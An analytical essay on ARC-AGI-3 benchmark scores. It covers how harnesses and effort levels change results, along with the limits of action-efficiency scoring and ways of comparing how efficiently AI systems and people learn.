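*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's competition, treats action efficiency as a measure of learning efficiency, but counting actions rewards careful thought as well as fast learning. Reasoning doesn't count as an action, so a model can think at great length before each move. People may press keys just to see what happens, since a wasted move takes them only about a second.

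### From under 1% to 100%

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model at the March release, 0.50% according to the foundation's revised April figures. An AI that finished only the first of five levels, at human efficiency, would score 6.7% on that game. It would score 0.50% overall if it did this in about one game in thirteen and scored zero in the rest.

In May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 still scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. ARC Prize then measured Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% in July and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% in September. ARC Prize also published a score of 99.9% for Astra the same day.

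The two Astra scores come from different harnesses, the software that feeds a model the game and carries out its moves. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes that it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own system, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on its earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for several levels of reasoning effort, meaning how much the model thinks before it answers. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports scores for newer models from the foundation's announcement in December:

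| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

The famous figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort levels, but the gap is still 36 points at maximum effort. Extra effort helps a lot with the Standard harness but makes almost no difference with the other one. This may be partly because a model that has lost its earlier reasoning has to work out the rules of the game again.

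Playing with the Standard harness is like leaving the room after every move and coming back with no memory except a page of notes. It treats all developers alike, so it is better for comparing models with each other. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because it gives the model something closer to a person's ordinary memory. But outsiders can't see what the system preserves, so they can't tell whether one company's lead comes from its model or from the software around it.

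OpenAI had already complained about the effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got beyond the first level on the official leaderboard. With the company's settings, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels. By contrast, Constantin (2026) credits the developers' software in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, and notes that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after Astra's launch. That title goes too far, because the models also improved greatly. Scores without the developers' software rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months.

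Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that rival developers can't use Astra's Provider Adapter. This objection matters less now that Google's Gemini 4 Argon has scored 97.5%, also using an adapter.

ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Live Science reports that it used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. But the median includes only people who finished the level, and ten players are too few to show how the model compares with the fastest learners in the population. The test's bonus also stops growing once the baseline is 1.15 times the AI's number of actions, so an AI that needs 87% as many actions as the baseline gets the same score as one that needs 50%.

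Using fewer actions didn't save money. At high effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra's run cost $18,817 for 55 environments, or about $340 each. The designers intended people to be able to finish each environment in about twenty minutes.

### Who did the learning?

Results from either harness could reflect training on similar games, the same problem that ruined the earlier puzzles. Developers had months to do such training between the release of ARC-AGI-3 and Astra's launch. The foundation made this harder by keeping most of the games private and making them unlike the public ones, but a model could still have learned a lot about how such games usually work. Many of the human testers had presumably played video games, so they had relevant experience too.

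High scores on the public games are even weaker evidence of learning ability. The ARC Prize foundation published a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying the moves of human players. Its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also lists a custom system called Tycho with 100% on the same games, a score the foundation doesn't verify.

Harnesses can also contain strategies that people worked out. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the others. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one of these. In another game, it scored 0% either way. The strategies worked on the games they suited, so the researchers had done much of the learning themselves.

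The foundation also concluded from the 97.1% that the models can see the games well enough and fail for other reasons. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that perception matters more than planning on ARC-AGI-3. Success in one game shows only that the model could read that game's grid. If perception is the obstacle, a low score partly reflects difficulty seeing the game rather than difficulty learning it.

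The credit is even harder to assign in the competition for independent teams. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won it with 72.56% on hidden games. Entries had to run offline on one graphics processor within nine hours. The winning score is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's on the Standard harness, though the games were different. But the teams had built their systems specifically for ARC-AGI-3, so the score reflects months of human work on the benchmark. In Chollet's terms, these systems have much larger priors for this kind of game than a general model.

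### A hundred million games

The best-known comparison between human and machine learning also depends on what is counted. According to *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, AlphaGo needed a hundred million games to reach the level of Lee Sedol, who has played about 50,000 in his life. AlphaGo therefore needed about 2,000 times as many games.

The ratio of a program's training games to Lee's depends on the program, and for AlphaGo Zero it falls to about 98. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. The highest estimate of the gap between fast and slow students was only elevenfold, so, measured by games played, AlphaGo Zero learned far more slowly than any ordinary person who takes up the game seriously.

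The ratio also depends on the unit. AlphaGo Zero examined about 1,600 positions before each move. Suppose that Lee considers 50 before each of his own moves, and that a game lasts 200 moves, half of them his:

| What counts as experience | Lee Sedol | Program | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games, AlphaGo | 50,000 | 100 million | 2,000 |
| Games, AlphaGo Zero | 50,000 | 4.9 million | 98 |
| Positions considered, AlphaGo Zero | 250 million | 1.6 trillion | about 6,000 |

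The 50 positions are a guess, but the ratio stays in the thousands if the true number is 100 or 200. However, Lee's total leaves out the games by other players that he studied and the Go problems he solved as a child. Adding them would make him look like a slower learner.

Lee also had help from evolution. If each of the 250,000 generations since our last common ancestor with the bonobo had 10,000 parents, 2.5 billion lives helped shape the human brain. Go is only a few thousand years old, but these ancestors left Lee with eyesight, memory and an ability to plan. AlphaGo had to do without these or get them from its designers.

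Evolution's contribution looks much smaller if one counts only the information people inherit, rather than the whole process that produced it. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. Chollet's formula counts only what is inherited, because priors are what a system has when it starts, however much it took to produce them.

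Comparing the training of language models with childhood raises a similar difficulty. Someone who hears and reads 15,000 words a day meets about 110 million by the age of twenty. Developers train large models on ten trillion tokens (pieces of words) or more, about 70,000 times as much language. But Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has received about $10^{15}$ bytes through the eyes, roughly 50 times as much data as the text used to train the largest models.

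So the child gets either far less data than the machine or far more, depending on how the data is counted. LeCun's figure exaggerates the child's useful experience, since much of what a child sees is repetitive, and children born blind also learn to talk and reason. Under Chollet's definition, only new information relevant to the task should count. Nobody has measured that for a child or a language model, so all these ratios are rough guides at best.

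### Learning that lasts, and learning that doesn't

AlphaGo's games and Astra's puzzles involve different kinds of learning. During training, developers adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Training needs huge amounts of data and works best where a computer can check the answers. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that models also need enough background knowledge of a field before they can automate work in it, whereas human reasoning doesn't depend on such knowledge. That overstates how well people reason without it. Steve Faloon's trained memory for digits didn't help him remember letters, and few excellent chess players would reason well about tax law without studying it.

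A model can also learn within a single conversation or task without changing its weights, by using everything in front of it, including its own earlier reasoning. The ARC-AGI-3 results are the best evidence about this kind of learning. ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them and plan its moves. The Provider Adapter's advantage suggests that good learning within a task depends heavily on keeping earlier work available. The winners of the competition's paper prize went further by giving a model a complete record of what it had seen and done and letting it search that record with code.

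This kind of learning has limits that don't show up in a twenty-minute game. Some models can take in about a million tokens at once, or roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. That is a lot for one puzzle, but an employee learns for years, and summarizing a long conversation to make it fit loses details that might matter later.

Lasting learning after release is much weaker. Conversations with ordinary users don't change the model's weights, which fits GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories. Developers partly make up for this by letting models save notes and read them later.

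Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes one of the newest tests to use this method. In November 2026, the company Artificial Analysis had nine models control a simulated humanoid robot. Each model got five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself before it faced new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they placed only five dishes in the rack in 90 attempts. But the published scores don't show how much the practice helped, because measuring that would require running the same models without it. The models also seem to have struggled mostly with gripping objects, which written notes may not help with.

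### Is lasting learning the main gap?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that AI systems' lack of lasting learning is a huge obstacle to replacing workers with them. He imagined a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after the first mistake and writes instructions for the next, who has never played either. However good the instructions became, no student would learn to play well. Reynolds has similar doubts about systems that can't keep new information. Naam estimates that someone who knows a project may be up to ten times as fast as a newcomer, which gives a rough idea of how much this learning helps at work.

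The ARC Prize Foundation sees the remaining gap in the ability to create new ideas. Faisal reports that it is developing ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, to test this as well as the ability to apply known ideas. Leading models went from under 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 without lasting learning, so they can pick up an unfamiliar game without it. But the games are too short for lasting learning to matter. A fair test of lasting learning would follow one system through months of the same job and compare it with a copy that started afresh every morning.

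Patel's saxophone example is also less convincing for some jobs than for others. A new programmer can learn from good notes how a company names its files, and a model can read those notes in seconds. Notes are much less useful for learning to sense which customers are about to leave, or how hard to press a saxophone key. The gap between how AI systems and people learn therefore probably matters most where people couldn't write down what they have learned.

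### What to compare with a person

An employer who wants a task done today should compare a person using her memory and tools to the whole AI system, including its harness. Comparing her to the model alone can be badly misleading. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright using real robot arms. The same model succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original control software and in all ten with a better version, and its median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

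A comparison of how efficiently machines and people learn from scratch should count all of the machine's training and everything that prepared the person, including evolution, childhood and school. The machine may then look far worse or somewhat better than the person, depending on whether one counts games, words or bytes. For a new puzzle, it makes sense to start counting when the machine and the person first see it, and to treat what they learned in training or childhood as prior knowledge. By that count, GPT-6 Astra learns ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than the median successful human player.

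A company deciding whether to train an AI for a job should compare it with all the people who would otherwise have to learn the job, because every copy of the model gets the skill at once. Suppose a person needs 100 hours to learn a new kind of tax form, and a developer needs the equivalent of 100,000 hours of examples to train a model to do it. The person learns a thousand times as efficiently, but 10,000 people would need a million hours between them, ten times as many as the model. Developers can also build the next model on the last one, while each new employee has to start from the beginning.
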